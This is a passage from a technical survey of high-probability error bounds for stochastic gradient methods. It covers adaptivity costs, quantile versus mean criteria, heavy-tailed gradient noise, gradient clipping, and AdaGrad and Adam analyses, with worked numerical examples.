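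The lower bound for the mean reuses the biased coin from the previous section. Here G = 1 and the two sample functions are |x| and |x − ρ|, one with probability (1 + b)/2 and the other with probability (1 − b)/2. The minimum is at 0 if |x| is more likely and at ρ if |x − ρ| is. Choosing the wrong point gives an error of bρ in either case, but the benchmarks differ. An algorithm that knows R can achieve an error of order 1/√T when the minimum is near and of order ρ/√T when it is at distance ρ. Relative to these benchmarks, wrongly going to ρ is therefore ρ times as bad as wrongly staying at 0.

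To control the mean, the algorithm must move to the wrong point with probability at most of order 1/ρ. T flips can make the decision that reliable only if b²T is at least of order log ρ. Carmon and Hinder set b = √(log ρ/(8T)) and show that every algorithm then has a price of adaptivity of at least √(log ρ)/32, as long as log ρ is at most of order T.

For ρ = T = 10⁶, b is about 0.0013 and a wrong journey produces an error of about 1,300. A wrong journey in one run out of 10,000 adds 0.13 to the mean error, which is 130 times the benchmark of 0.001. The 99% quantile doesn't change, because these failures make up only 0.01% of runs and fall within the 1% that the quantile excludes, however far away they end. A quantile guarantee therefore needs enough evidence to make mistakes rarer than δ, but they don't have to be rarer than 1/ρ.

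The algorithm must still find the right scale. Carmon and Hinder place the minimum at one of the distances 1, e, e², and so on up to ρ, which gives about 14 candidates for ρ = 10⁶. Each stochastic gradient is 1 or −1, and a slight bias in its sign indicates whether the current point is left or right of the minimum. The algorithm therefore does a binary search in which each answer may be wrong. Identifying one of n candidates takes about log n units of information, and here log n is about log log ρ.

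The price of adaptivity grows more slowly with ρ for the quantile than for the expectation, but it may not be smaller at ordinary values of ρ. For the quantile, the best known algorithm, from Carmon and Hinder (2022), has a price of adaptivity of order log(log(ρT)/δ). With constants dropped, δ = 0.01 and T = 10⁶, this is below √(log ρ) only once ρ exceeds about 10³⁷. The lower bound for the quantile covers only algorithms that use a single gradient from each sample. It is not known whether the bound extends to algorithms that can examine the whole sample function.

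The result is consistent with the earlier calculation that turned a high-probability bound into a bound on the mean. That calculation needs one algorithm whose bound holds for every δ, whereas the 2022 algorithm uses a δ chosen before the run. A guarantee for all δ at once would also bound the mean, so it must be weaker by an amount that grows with log ρ.

If the gradient bound is also unknown, up to a factor ℓ, even the quantile price of adaptivity becomes polynomial. Carmon and Hinder show this with two problems that differ only in rare samples. In the first, every sample is a shallow function with its minimum at ρ. In the second, about λ of the samples in a run of T steps are steep functions with their minimum at 0, and the rest are the same shallow function. They choose λ so that a run contains no steep sample with probability at least 2δ; for δ = 0.01, λ is 2.8. Such a run is the same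 for both problems, so the price is at least of order min(ℓ, ρ)√(log(1/δ)/T), up to a cap of order √(T/log(1/δ)).

### Minimax quantiles

Ma and colleagues provide a general framework for such comparisons. The minimax risk is the smallest worst-case mean error that any procedure can achieve. Their minimax quantile replaces the mean with the (1 − δ)-quantile of the error. Because the procedure is chosen after δ is fixed, the best procedure may differ from one δ to the next. For convex G-Lipschitz problems with known R, the minimax quantile is of order GR√(log(1/δ)/T) (see the first section).

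When only the variance σ² is known, the mean estimator with the best average error may not be the safest in a single run. The sample mean has the best expected squared error, but by Catoni's result from the first section, the (1 − δ)-quantile of its squared error can be of order σ²/(δT). The median-of-means estimator splits the data into groups, averages each group and returns the median of these averages. With the number of groups chosen for δ, the same quantile is of order σ² log(1/δ)/T. For Gaussian data the two criteria do not conflict, and Ma and colleagues show that the sample mean is optimal up to constants for every δ up to 1/4.

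Gaussian noise doesn't always remove the conflict, though. El Hanchi, Maddison and Erdogdu (2024), in *Minimax Linear Regression under the Quantile Risk*, prove that ordinary least squares is exactly optimal for every δ in linear regression with Gaussian noise. But for estimating the variance of Gaussian data with a known mean, they find that the usual sample variance is not optimal for quantiles.

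In regression the mean can even be useless as a criterion. Suppose each input is 0 or 1 with equal chance. All n inputs are 0 with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and then the data contain no information about the slope, so the worst-case error is unbounded. The minimax risk is infinite for every n, while the minimax quantile is finite when δ exceeds 2⁻ⁿ, which is about one in a billion for n = 30. El Hanchi and colleagues also show that a procedure that is optimal for the quantile stays optimal if we measure the error on another increasing scale, such as its square. This is not true for the mean, because squaring gives rare large errors more weight.

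*Minimax Quantile Lower Bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making with Privacy* (Bongole, Zamani and colleagues, 2026) extends the framework to problems where earlier choices affect which data arrive next, as in SGD. One example is the two-armed bandit, in which a player repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown average rewards. Over T rounds, the player's total loss compared with always choosing the better option has a minimax quantile of at least order √(T log(1/δ)).

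### Choosing the step size

The user should decide which error matters before choosing the step size. If the harm is proportional to the error, the constant step tuned for the mean is the right choice, and the table suggests it loses little at δ = 0.01. For a fixed accuracy and a very small δ, the harmonic schedule is better, provided the user knows R and T.

The harmonic schedule also requires returning the average of the iterates, because its guarantee does not cover the last one. In the example with 2,763 steps, its step size grows from 0.0035 to 0.13, and the final value is ten times the step tuned for the mean. On a nearly flat function, the noise alone would spread the last iterate by about 1.1, which is more than the starting distance of 1, but it would spread the average by only about 0.17.

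## What happens when the noise has heavier tails?

When the noise has a power-law tail, the error bound for plain SGD grows like a power of 1/δ instead of logarithmically, because one very long noise vector can cause a large error in a run. The Chernoff method no longer applies, since it needs finite exponential moments and such noise has none. Clipping long gradients restores the logarithmic dependence.

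The inequality from the martingale section that holds on every run shows how much damage one vector can do. On a domain of diameter D, a noise vector of length M adds up to MD/T to the error of the average point through the inner-product sum. Now replace the sub-Gaussian assumption with a weaker one:

E[‖ξ_t‖^p | past] ≤ σ^p for some p with 1 < p ≤ 2

For p = 2 this is a variance bound. For p < 2 the variance may be infinite. By Markov's inequality and a union bound, all T noise vectors are shorter than σ(T/δ)^(1/p) with probability at least 1 − δ, and some distributions come close to this limit. A single vector of that length adds up to

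σD / (T^(1−1/p) δ^(1/p))

With p = 2, σ = D = 1 and T = 10⁶, this is 0.01 at δ = 0.01 and 1 at δ = 10⁻⁶. When the noise never exceeded 1 in length, the limit on the whole inner-product sum was 0.0030 and 0.0053 at the same two values of δ.

### A rare large value near the end of the run

Sadiev, Danilova and colleagues (2023) prove in *High-Probability Bounds for Stochastic Optimization and Variational Inequalities* that bounded noise variance alone does not guarantee a logarithmic dependence on δ for plain SGD. Their example is the one-dimensional quadratic f(x) = μx²/2 with a constant step size η. A run succeeds if it ends with x² below ε.

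The noise is zero at every step except the last, where it equals b or −b with probability σ²/(2b²) each and zero otherwise, with b = 2√ε/η. The variance at that step is σ². With this noise, the step size must satisfy two conflicting requirements.

- Without noise, each step multiplies x by 1 − ημ. The run has to come within √ε of the minimum by this shrinking alone, which takes about log(|x_1|/√ε)/(ημ) steps when ημ is small. A small η makes this slow.
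- If the large value occurs, it moves the last iterate by ηb = 2√ε, which is enough to carry it out of the target region. This happens with probability σ²/b² = η²σ²/(4ε), so η can be at most 2√(δε)/σ.

Together they give

T ≥ (σ / (2μ√(δε))) · log(|x_1|/√ε)

The number of steps grows at least like 1/√δ. Fatkhullin, Hübler and Lan (2026), in *Can SGD Handle Heavy-Tailed Noise?*, point out that this power isn't tight, which we can see by changing the example so that the large value can occur at any of the last 1/(ημ) steps. A jump in that window shrinks by a factor of at most about e before the run ends, so b has to be e times larger, but the jump has 1/(ημ) chances to happen. The failure probability becomes about ησ²/(4e²με), and the number of steps grows like 1/δ, as it does in the bound from Markov's inequality. Catoni's result for the sample mean, which is SGD with step size 1/t, has the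 same dependence on δ.

The table uses μ = σ = x_1 = 1 and ε = 0.01. Its last column gives the noise term for clipped SGD, σ² log(1/δ)/(μ²ε), without constants.

| δ | Large value only at the last step | Large value at any of the last 1/(ημ) steps | Clipped SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 115 | 780 | 460 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 11,500 | 7.8 million | 1,400 |
| 10⁻¹² | 11.5 million | 7.8 × 10¹² | 2,800 |

The noise in this example depends on η, T and ε, so an opponent picks it after seeing the algorithm. That is normal for a worst-case bound, and the guarantees of Sadiev and colleagues for clipped SGD hold against the same opponent. The example doesn't contradict the sub-Gaussian theorems, because its noise is sub-Gaussian with a large norm constant. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the last step has noise of ±1,000 with probability one in a million, which gives a constant of 264, as for the dataset with one unusual example.

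### An infinite mean and a harmless run

When p < 2, the mean error of SGD can be infinite after one step. In the standard example, which Fatkhullin and colleagues discuss, f(x) = x²/2 on the whole line and the run starts at the minimum, x_1 = 0. After one step x_2 = −ηξ_1, so the mean of f(x_2) is η²E[ξ_1²]/2, which is infinite for every η > 0 if the noise has infinite variance.

Suppose the noise satisfies P(|ξ| ≥ u) = 1/u² for u ≥ 1, so that every moment below the second is finite but the variance is infinite. With η = 0.01, the (1 − δ)-quantile of f(x_2) is 0.00005/δ, which is 0.0001 at the median, 0.005 at δ = 0.01, and 50 only at δ = 10⁻⁶. Although f(x_2) is small in nearly every run, its expectation is infinite, and a user who reads only the expectation would conclude that the method fails completely.

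Repeating the experiment would not reveal the infinite mean either, because the average error over n runs typically grows like 0.00005 · log n. A million runs would give an average of roughly 0.0007. The infinite mean in this example reflects only how fast the tail falls, so the quantiles better describe the errors that occur.

The infinity also depends on how fast f grows. On |x| instead of x²/2, the same step has a finite mean error. Fatkhullin and colleagues show that the mean error of plain SGD converges for convex f if the domain has diameter D and the stochastic gradients satisfy E[‖ĝ_t‖^p] ≤ G^p. With η = R/(G T^(1/p)), it is at most

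5 G D^(2−p) R^(p−1) / T^(1−1/p)

Up to a constant factor, no first-order method has a better worst-case mean error than plain SGD, and clipping makes a difference only at small δ. For p = 1.5, T = 10⁶ and D = R = G = 1, the mean bound is 0.05. At δ = 0.01, Markov's inequality turns this into a bound of 5, which is five times the largest possible error.

### A lower bound for steps fixed in advance

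Fatkhullin and colleagues show that for p < 2, at least on an unbounded domain, no better proof could remove the power of 1/δ. Their result covers every method that returns x_1 − Σ γ_t ĝ_t with coefficients γ_t chosen before the run. This includes SGD with preset step sizes, whether it returns the last iterate or the average, as well as momentum and Nesterov's accelerated method.

The noise in the proof has a symmetric α-stable distribution with α between p and 2, so its tail falls like u^(−α). A sum of independent draws with weights γ_t has the same distribution as one draw multiplied by (Σ|γ_t|^α)^(1/α), so the sum stays non-Gaussian however many draws are added.

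The objective has slope −a to the left of zero and becomes flat a little to the right of it. The run starts on the slope at distance R from the flat part. Write B for the sum of the |γ_t|. The true gradients can move the returned point to the right by at most aB. With probability at least δ, the noise moves it to the left by at least 2aB, if a is chosen so that this push is just likely enough. The run then ends further from the minimum than it started, and its error is at least aR. The largest a that works for every choice of coefficients gives an error of at least

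(R/2) · (1/(4αδ))^(1/α) / (T − 1)^(1−1/α)

This is the same effect of one long vector as before, with α in place of p. For α = 1.5 and T = 10⁶, the limit is 0.033R at δ = 0.01 and 0.70R at δ = 0.0001. Reaching accuracy ε takes at least order ε^(−α/(α−1)) δ^(−1/(α−1)) samples, so for α = 1.5, making the failure probability ten times smaller multiplies this minimum by 100.

Two small gaps remain. α must be strictly larger than p, and the matching upper bound needs a bounded domain, while the lower bound uses the whole line. The lower bound also doesn't apply to methods whose coefficients depend on the observed gradients, the simplest of which is clipping.

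### Clipping and its bias

Clipped SGD chooses a threshold τ > 0 and shortens every stochastic gradient that is longer:

x_{t+1} = x_t − η clip_τ(ĝ_t), where clip_τ(g) = min(1, τ/‖g‖) · g

Clipping preserves the direction of each stochastic gradient but can change their mean. In the first section, two examples have gradients 3 and −1, so the true gradient is 1. Clipping at τ = 2 gives 2 and −1, with mean 0.5. Clipping at τ = 1 gives 1 and −1, with mean 0, so the expected SGD step would be zero. The error of a clipped gradient thus has a part with mean zero, which a martingale inequality can control, and a bias that doesn't cancel over time.

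Sadiev and colleagues bound both parts. If the true gradient has length at most τ/2 and the noise satisfies the p-th moment condition, then given the past

- the clipped gradient differs from its own mean by at most 2τ,
- its variance is at most 18σ^p τ^(2−p),
- its bias has length at most 2^p σ^p / τ^(p−1).

Clipping changes a gradient only when the noise is longer than τ/2, which by Markov's inequality happens with probability at most (2σ/τ)^p. It then typically removes a part of order τ, so the bias is at most of order σ^p/τ^(p−1).

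Clipping gives each term the fixed bound that Freedman's inequality requires, even if the original variance is infinite. It also introduces bias, which the proof adds up over the run.

### Choosing the threshold

A higher threshold reduces the bias but allows larger jumps. On a domain of diameter D, the clipped noise and the bias contribute three terms to the error of the average point. Without constants, and divided by D, they are

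σ^p/τ^(p−1) + √(σ^p τ^(2−p) log(1/δ)/T) + τ log(1/δ)/T

The first is the bias, and the other two come from Freedman's inequality. All three are equal when

τ = σ (T/log(1/δ))^(1/p)

and each is then σ(log(1/δ)/T)^(1−1/p). For p = 2, σ = 1, T = 10⁶ and δ = 0.01, the threshold is 466 and each term is 0.0021. A threshold ten times lower raises the bias to 0.021, and one ten times higher raises the last term to 0.021.

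This threshold grows with T, so the algorithm clips very few gradients. If the second moment of the stochastic gradient is at most σ², each gradient is longer than τ with probability at most log(1/δ)/T. At δ = 0.01, a run of a million steps therefore clips at most about 4.6 gradients on average. The other steps are plain SGD, and the clipped gradients are the ones that would otherwise have introduced a power of 1/δ into the bound.

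### Finite variance is enough

Carmon and Hinder prove that with p = 2 clipping restores the sub-Gaussian rate completely, including the constant power of the logarithm. They assume that f is convex and that the stochastic gradients have second moment at most G². Their method moves every iterate back into the ball of radius R around the starting point, so the distance to x* never exceeds 2R and the circular argument of the unbounded case doesn't arise. With

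η = R/(G√T) and τ = G√T/√log(1/δ)

the average point has error of order GR√(log(1/δ)/T) with probability at least 1 − δ. Adding up the terms of their proof with R = G = 1 and T = 10⁶ gives a bound of about 0.016 at δ = 0.01 and 0.025 at δ = 10⁻⁶. For plain SGD, Markov's inequality applied to a mean of 0.001 gives 0.1 and 1,000.

The product ητ equals R/√log(1/δ), so at δ = 0.01 no single gradient can move the parameter by more than about 0.47R. This helps on the dataset with one unusual example in a million. If the run draws that example, the parameter moves by 0.47 instead of 7. For T = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the theorem of Liu and colleagues gave a limit of 43 on this dataset. The clipped method needs only the second moment, which is 2, and its limit is about 0.23.

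Carmon and Hinder's lower bound for known R and G, described in the section on logarithmic factors, holds even when every stochastic gradient has length at most G. The best achievable quantile therefore has the same order whether the gradients are bounded or have only a finite second moment. As long as the variance is finite, the choice of algorithm matters more than the tail of the noise. A disadvantage is that the threshold depends on δ, so each run has a guarantee for only one δ.

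Sadiev and colleagues prove a similar result for smooth convex f on an unbounded domain. They make their assumptions only on a ball of radius 3R around x* and show by induction that the run probably never leaves it. Their threshold again limits each step to a fraction of R of order 1/log(T/δ). Up to logarithms, the number of steps needed for accuracy ε is the larger of LR²/ε and (σR/ε)^(p/(p−1)).

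### Current rates for clipped SGD

For p < 2, the heavier tail makes a slower rate in T unavoidable for any algorithm. When σR/ε = 100, the formula above gives 10⁴ steps for p = 2, 10⁶ for p = 1.5 and 10¹² for p = 1.2.

Liu (2025), in *Clipped Gradient Methods for Nonsmooth Convex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, proves that for convex, G-Lipschitz f the average point of clipped SGD has error of order

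GR/√T + σR (log(1/δ)/T)^(1−1/p) + GR log(1/δ)/T

with probability at least 1 − δ. The best earlier result for general p had the full factor log(1/δ) instead of its power 1 − 1/p. For p = 1.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this lowers the factor from 13.8 to 2.4. For μ-strongly convex f, the middle term becomes σ²(log(1/δ)/T)^(2−2/p)/μ. Liu also proves lower bounds of the same form as these middle terms, for δ below 1/10 and T large enough.

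The table shows the middle term for σ = R = 1 and T = 10⁶, without constants. The last column is T^(−(1−1/p))/δ, the bound for plain SGD from Markov's inequality.

| p | Clipped SGD, δ = 0.01 | Clipped SGD, δ = 10⁻⁶ | Plain SGD by Markov's inequality, δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0021 | 0.0037 | 0.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.017 | 0.024 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 10 |

For small p the rate is so slow that clipping a million-step run still leaves a large error. Asking for more confidence costs little.

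Liu's October 2026 paper proves the same rates for the last iterate, which is the point users usually keep. The section on logarithmic factors gave the result for p = 2 and Lipschitz f, and the paper also covers every p between 1 and 2 as well as smooth f. The only earlier high-probability bound for the last iterate applied to smooth convex f and shrank as T^(−(2/3)(1−1/p)), ignoring logarithmic factors. For p = 2 and T = 10⁶, that is 0.01, compared with 0.001 for the new rate.

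Some gaps remain between the upper and lower bounds. For smooth f, nobody has proved a high-probability lower bound, although Liu expects the rates to be optimal. Another gap appears when the noise spreads over many directions. Let s be the p-th moment scale of the noise along its worst direction and σ the scale of its length, as in the directional and norm versions of the sub-Gaussian condition. Liu applies Freedman's inequality with the variance along one direction instead of the variance of the whole vector, which replaces σ with s^(1/p) σ^(1−1/p) in the part of the upper bound that contains δ. The lower bound has only s there. For Gaussian noise in a million dimensions, σ/s is about 1,000, so for p = 2 these parts of the bounds differ by a factor of about 32.

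The refinement also adds a term of order GR/T, multiplied by a factor that can reach σ²/s² when p < 2. If σ/s = 1,000, this term is guaranteed to fall below GR/√T only after about 10¹² steps, so the gain is mostly theoretical for now.

A more practical limitation is that the step size and threshold depend on p, T and the noise scale. Liu notes that p is usually unknown and hard to estimate reliably. Plain SGD can use the step size 2/(μt), which doesn't depend on p or T. Fatkhullin and colleagues show that, for strongly convex f, SGD with this step size achieves the best possible dependence on ε at any fixed δ.

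### Normalisation

Normalised SGD divides each gradient estimate by its length, so every step has length η however large the noise is. It has no threshold to tune. But normalising a single stochastic gradient creates the same severe bias as clipping at a very low threshold, so these methods usually reduce the noise first, by averaging a batch of gradients or by using momentum, which averages over recent steps.

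Fatkhullin and colleagues report that existing normalised methods depend on 1/δ only through powers of log(1/δ). For plain SGD on smooth non-convex f, with any preset schedule of non-increasing steps, they prove a lower bound of order ε^(−2p/(p−1)) δ^(−1/(p−1)) on the number of samples needed to find a point with gradient norm at most ε. Clipping and normalisation lower the exponent of 1/ε to 2 + p/(p−1). For p = 1.5 the exponent falls from 6 to 5, a factor of ten in samples at ε = 0.1, and the bound for plain SGD has a further factor of order 1/δ². Plain SGD is therefore worse even at a fixed δ, unlike in the convex case.

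### Between sub-Gaussian and power-law noise

Much noise has tails heavier than a Gaussian but lighter than any power law, and here plain SGD can still have useful guarantees. Sub-Weibull noise satisfies

P(‖ξ_t‖ ≥ u | past) ≤ 2 exp(−(u/K)^(1/θ))

for a scale K and a tail parameter θ. The case θ = 1/2 is sub-Gaussian and larger θ means heavier tails. Madden and colleagues, in the 2024 version of their work, prove that for smooth non-convex f plain SGD keeps the 1/√T rate under such noise, up to powers of log T and log(1/δ) that grow with θ.

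Lognormal noise, whose logarithm is Gaussian, is heavier than sub-Weibull noise for every θ, yet all its moments are finite. Tong and colleagues cover it with the condition

E[exp(log^β(‖ξ_t‖/K + 1)) | past] ≤ 2

where β > 1 and log^β means the logarithm raised to the power β. Every lognormal variable satisfies this for each β below 2 and some K.

Freedman's inequality bounds the effect of these tails when f is convex and the domain is bounded. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all T noise vectors have length at most M. We replace any longer vector by zero and subtract the small mean that this creates. The replacement changes nothing with probability at least 1 − δ, and the terms now have a fixed limit of about MD. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the inner-product sum adds at most the usual variance term, σD√(2 log(1/δ)/T), plus a jump term of about (2/3)MD log(1/δ)/T. The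 table gives M and the jump term for T = 10⁶ and D = K = 1.

| Noise | M at δ = 0.01 | Jump term at δ = 0.01 | Jump term at δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian (θ = 1/2) | 4.4 | 0.00001 | 0.00005 |
| Sub-Weibull, θ = 1 | 19 | 0.00006 | 0.0003 |
| Lognormal type, β = 2 | 78 | 0.0002 | 0.002 |
| Sub-Weibull, θ = 2 | 365 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| Variance at most 1, nothing more | 10,000 | 0.03 | 9 |

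For comparison, the variance term is 0.0030σ at δ = 0.01 and 0.0053σ at δ = 10⁻⁶. At δ = 0.01 the heavier tails in the first four rows hardly matter, and plain SGD behaves almost as if the noise were bounded. The order of the rows also differs from the theoretical order of the tails, because lognormal-type noise with β = 2 becomes heavier than sub-Weibull noise with θ = 2 only at probabilities below about 10⁻³², which are too small to matter in any training run.

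The bound of Tong and colleagues for smooth non-convex f is much more pessimistic. Every term in it carries the factor

exp(2 log^(1/β)(T/δ))

which is essentially the square of the largest noise vector in the run. It grows more slowly than any power of T/δ, so the bound still tends to zero. For β = 2 and T = 10⁶ the factor is about 5,300 at δ = 0.01 and 37,000 at δ = 10⁻⁶. Making failures ten thousand times rarer therefore costs only a factor of 7, but the starting level is high. With step sizes 1/√t and all hidden constants set to 1, the bound on the average squared gradient norm is about 50 after a million steps and falls below 1 only after more than 10¹² steps.

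Part of this factor comes from the proof, which uses the largest vector to bound a whole sum. The analysis of clipped SGD removes an assumption that limits the step size times the gradient norm, but it keeps the same factor. For convex f, Carmon and Hinder's theorem covers lognormal noise, because its variance is finite, and the bound grows with the confidence level only as √log(1/δ).

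## Do these results cover the way neural networks are trained?

These results cover neural network training only in part. High-probability theorems exist for the adaptive optimisers AdaGrad and Adam and for SGD on shuffled data. But for adaptive methods, the theorems whose bounds depend logarithmically on δ require light-tailed noise, and the noise measured on transformers often appears to have heavier tails. For Muon, a recent optimiser for large language models, the published guarantees seem to hold only in expectation.

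### Measurements of gradient noise

In 2019 Simsekli and colleagues argued from experiments on image classifiers that minibatch noise follows an α-stable distribution with α below 2. This is the power-law distribution from the lower bound in the previous section, and its p-th moment is finite only for p < α. According to Liu and colleagues, Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues found in 2020 that the noise was close to sub-Gaussian for a ResNet, an image network, but heavy-tailed for BERT, a transformer trained on text. Tong and colleagues describe the question as still open. Xie and colleagues (2023) reject power-law tails for minibatch noise, while Battash and colleagues (2024) support the α-stable model.

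Recent measurements on transformers mostly point to heavy-tailed noise. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) trained nanoGPT, a small GPT-style model, on web text and estimated the tail index by Simsekli's method. The noise was heavy-tailed, and its length grew linearly with the length of the gradient. *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Zhang and Lin, 2026) estimated a separate index for each weight matrix of a transformer with 287 million parameters. The indices were near 2 for the attention matrices and between 1.18 and 1.27 for the matrices that project the output of a feed-forward block back down.

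If those estimates are right, the lowest one determines which theorem applies to the whole network. The noise vector is at least as long as its part in any one matrix, so its length has no more finite moments than the part with the heaviest tail. At the rate clipped and normalised methods reach for smooth non-convex f, halving the target gradient norm multiplies the number of stochastic gradients by 16 when p = 2 and by 256 when p = 1.2.

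### Why the tests disagree

Simsekli's estimator uses the scaling rule from the previous section, by which K independent α-stable copies add up to one copy multiplied by K^(1/α). We split the observed noise values into groups of K, add up each group, and compute

1/α = (average of log|group sum| − average of log|single value|) / log K

For Gaussian values this gives α = 2. The values are the coordinates of the noise vector, so the method assumes that the noise has the same distribution in every parameter of a network. If the noise in each coordinate is exactly Gaussian but the standard deviations differ, the estimate can fall well below 2. For example, when the logarithms of the standard deviations are themselves Gaussian with standard deviation 1, about two thirds of the coordinates have a standard deviation within a factor of 2.7 of the median. With groups of 1,000 randomly mixed coordinates,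 the estimator then returns about 1.55, although no coordinate has a heavy tail. Xie and colleagues tested parameters and minibatches separately, and found power laws across the parameters of a network but usually not across minibatches.

Pooling different steps of a run has the same effect. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 10 for the first 1% of steps and 1 afterwards, the pooled values have a standard deviation of 1.41. They exceed five standard deviations about 8,000 times as often as Gaussian values with the same standard deviation would. The theorems only need a bound on the noise at each step given the past, so pooled data can look heavy-tailed even when each step satisfies the sub-Gaussian assumption. A single σ would still have to be large enough for the noisiest steps.

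To match the assumptions, a test must hold the parameters fixed and measure the length of the whole noise vector. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this for a language model fine-tuned on a classification task with LoRA, a method that trains only small added matrices. At selected checkpoints, it computes the gradient over the entire training set, then measures the distance between that gradient and the average gradient of each minibatch of four examples.

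Whether the noise looks heavy-tailed also depends on the batch size. If one example in a thousand has a very large gradient, a batch of 4 contains one with probability 0.4%, and the noise looks heavy-tailed. A batch of 4,000 typically contains about four, and the noise looks much closer to Gaussian. Under a true α-stable law, averaging would not change the shape of the distribution and would reduce the noise more slowly. For α = 1.2, a batch 100 times larger shrinks the noise by a factor of about 2.2, compared with 10 when the variance is finite. Checking how the noise shrinks with the batch size would therefore separate the two explanations better than a single histogram.

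With a finite dataset, the gradient noise at fixed parameters is bounded, so an estimated tail index below 2 can describe only the range of values observed in the experiment. That range may still be what matters for a run of ordinary length.

### An adaptive step size depends on the noise it multiplies

Few large networks are trained with plain SGD. The usual methods divide each step by a running measure of past gradient sizes. The simplest is AdaGrad-Norm:

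x_{t+1} = x_t − (η/b_t) ĝ_t, where b_t² = b_0² + ‖ĝ_1‖² + … + ‖ĝ_t‖²

AdaGrad itself keeps a separate sum for each coordinate. In the martingale proofs, the noise term at step t was an inner product of ξ_t with a vector known before step t, so its mean given the past was zero. Here the noise term is ⟨∇f(x_t), ξ_t⟩/b_t, and b_t depends on ξ_t through ĝ_t, so the mean need not be zero.

The resulting bias can reverse the average direction of the step. For example, suppose a parameter has true gradient 1, and its stochastic gradient is 9 with probability 0.2 and −1 with probability 0.8. If the sum before this step is 1, then ĝ_t/b_t is 9/√82 = 0.99 when the stochastic gradient is 9 and −1/√2 = −0.71 when it is −1. The mean is −0.37, so the method moves uphill on average. The bias shrinks as the sum grows. When the earlier sum is 10,000, the mean is 0.0099, close to the 0.0100 that a fixed b_t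 of 100 would give.

One simple fix is to compute the step size without the current gradient, which restores the martingale property. Zhu and Huang (2026), in *High-probability convergence of adaptive, proximal, and clipped Adam-type methods*, do this for an Adam-type method, and log(1/δ) then multiplies only a term of order 1/T. But they assume bounded gradients and fixed lower and upper limits, m and M, on the divisors, and the step size may be at most m²/(2LM). Adam's divisor is guaranteed only to be at least a small constant, typically 10⁻⁸, so with L = M = 1 the step size could be at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Leaving out the current gradient also removes a protection, because a sudden large gradient no longer enlarges its own divisor.

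Kavis, Levy and Cevher (2022), in *High Probability Bounds for a Class of Non-Convex Algorithms with AdaGrad Stepsize*, keep the method unchanged and divide the basic inequality by the step size before summing over steps. The noise term becomes ⟨∇f(x_t), ξ_t⟩, which is again a martingale difference, but the bound now contains the largest loss gap along the run, multiplied by the final b_T. They prove that this gap grows only like log T + log(1/δ) with high probability, assuming that no stochastic gradient exceeds a fixed length. This assumption again rules out quadratics on the whole space.

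### The proxy step size

Liu and colleagues avoid both the division and the bounded gradients. They compare b_t with a proxy that uses the true gradient at step t instead of the noisy one:

a_t² = b_{t−1}² + ‖∇f(x_t)‖²

The proxy a_t is known before step t, so ⟨∇f(x_t), ξ_t⟩/a_t has mean zero given the past, and the exponential-moment argument applies to it. The algorithm never computes a_t, which is used only in the proof.

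It remains to pay for replacing b_t with a_t. Since a_t² and b_t² differ by ‖∇f(x_t)‖² − ‖ĝ_t‖², and since a_t ≥ ‖∇f(x_t)‖ and b_t ≥ ‖ĝ_t‖, a short calculation gives

|1/b_t − 1/a_t| ≤ ‖ξ_t‖ / (a_t b_t)

The error in the noise term is therefore at most ‖ξ_t‖ times the product of ‖∇f(x_t)‖/a_t and ‖ξ_t‖/b_t. Let M be the length of the longest noise vector in the run, and let Δ_1 be the gap between f(x_1) and a lower bound on f. Using xy ≤ (x² + y²)/2 and adding up over the run, we get

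Σ ‖∇f(x_t)‖²/b_t ≤ Δ_1/η − Σ ⟨∇f(x_t), ξ_t⟩/a_t + (M/2) Σ (‖∇f(x_t)‖²/a_t² + ‖ξ_t‖²/b_t²) + (Lη/2) Σ ‖ĝ_t‖²/b_t²

Normalisation helps because it keeps the last sum small. Each squared gradient is divided by a total that includes it, so the sum is at most 2 log(b_T/b_0) whatever the gradients are. For a million gradients of length about 1 and b_0 = 1, this bound is 13.8, whereas the squared gradients add up to a million. The two sums multiplied by M are also logarithmic, although this is harder to prove. The left-hand side is at least (1/b_T) Σ ‖∇f(x_t)‖², and b_T is of order σ√T when the noise dominates. Dividing by T gives a rate of 1/√T.

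### What the AdaGrad bound costs

The theorem of Liu and colleagues for AdaGrad-Norm assumes sub-Gaussian noise and a smooth f. It holds for every choice of η and b_0, so the user doesn't have to know L, σ or Δ_1, which set the step size in their theorem for plain SGD. When σ is zero, the rate improves to 1/T up to logarithms.

The cost is a polylogarithmic factor on the leading term. The average squared gradient norm is of order g(δ) · σ/√T, plus a smaller term. Up to constants, and with Δ_1 = L = σ = 1,

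g(δ) = 1 + c(δ)√log(T/δ) + log √T, where c(δ) = log(1/δ) + log T + log √T

The proof bounds M with a union bound over the steps, which introduces the factor √log(T/δ). For T = 10⁶, g is about 120 at δ = 0.01 and 190 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The corresponding constant in the SGD theorem is 5 at both values of δ. Under their stronger assumption, Kavis and colleagues get a factor of roughly 30 at δ = 0.01, again with constants dropped.

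For AdaGrad with one step size per coordinate, the theorem bounds the square of the sum of the absolute gradient entries. The bound depends on the noise through the sum of the coordinates' noise scales, which is σ√d if noise of total length σ is spread evenly over d coordinates. Other terms in the bound grow in proportion to d.

When the noise has only a finite variance, AdaGrad's normalisation is not enough to guarantee an error bound that grows only polynomially in log(1/δ). *Revisiting AdaGrad in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2026) constructs one fixed convex problem, with bounded iterates, on which no such bound for the average of the points visited can shrink like a power of T. A bound with a 1/δ dependence is still possible there.

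### Adam under light-tailed noise

Adam keeps two running averages in each coordinate, one of gradients and one of squared gradients:

m_t = β_1 m_{t−1} + (1 − β_1) ĝ_t and v_t = β_2 v_{t−1} + (1 − β_2) ĝ_t²

Adam then moves the coordinate by −η m_t/(√v_t + ε_0), where ε_0 is a small constant. Typical values are β_1 = 0.9 and β_2 = 0.999, so v_t averages the squared gradients over roughly the last 1,000 steps. Older gradients lose weight, so v_t can fall as well as rise, unlike the sum in AdaGrad.

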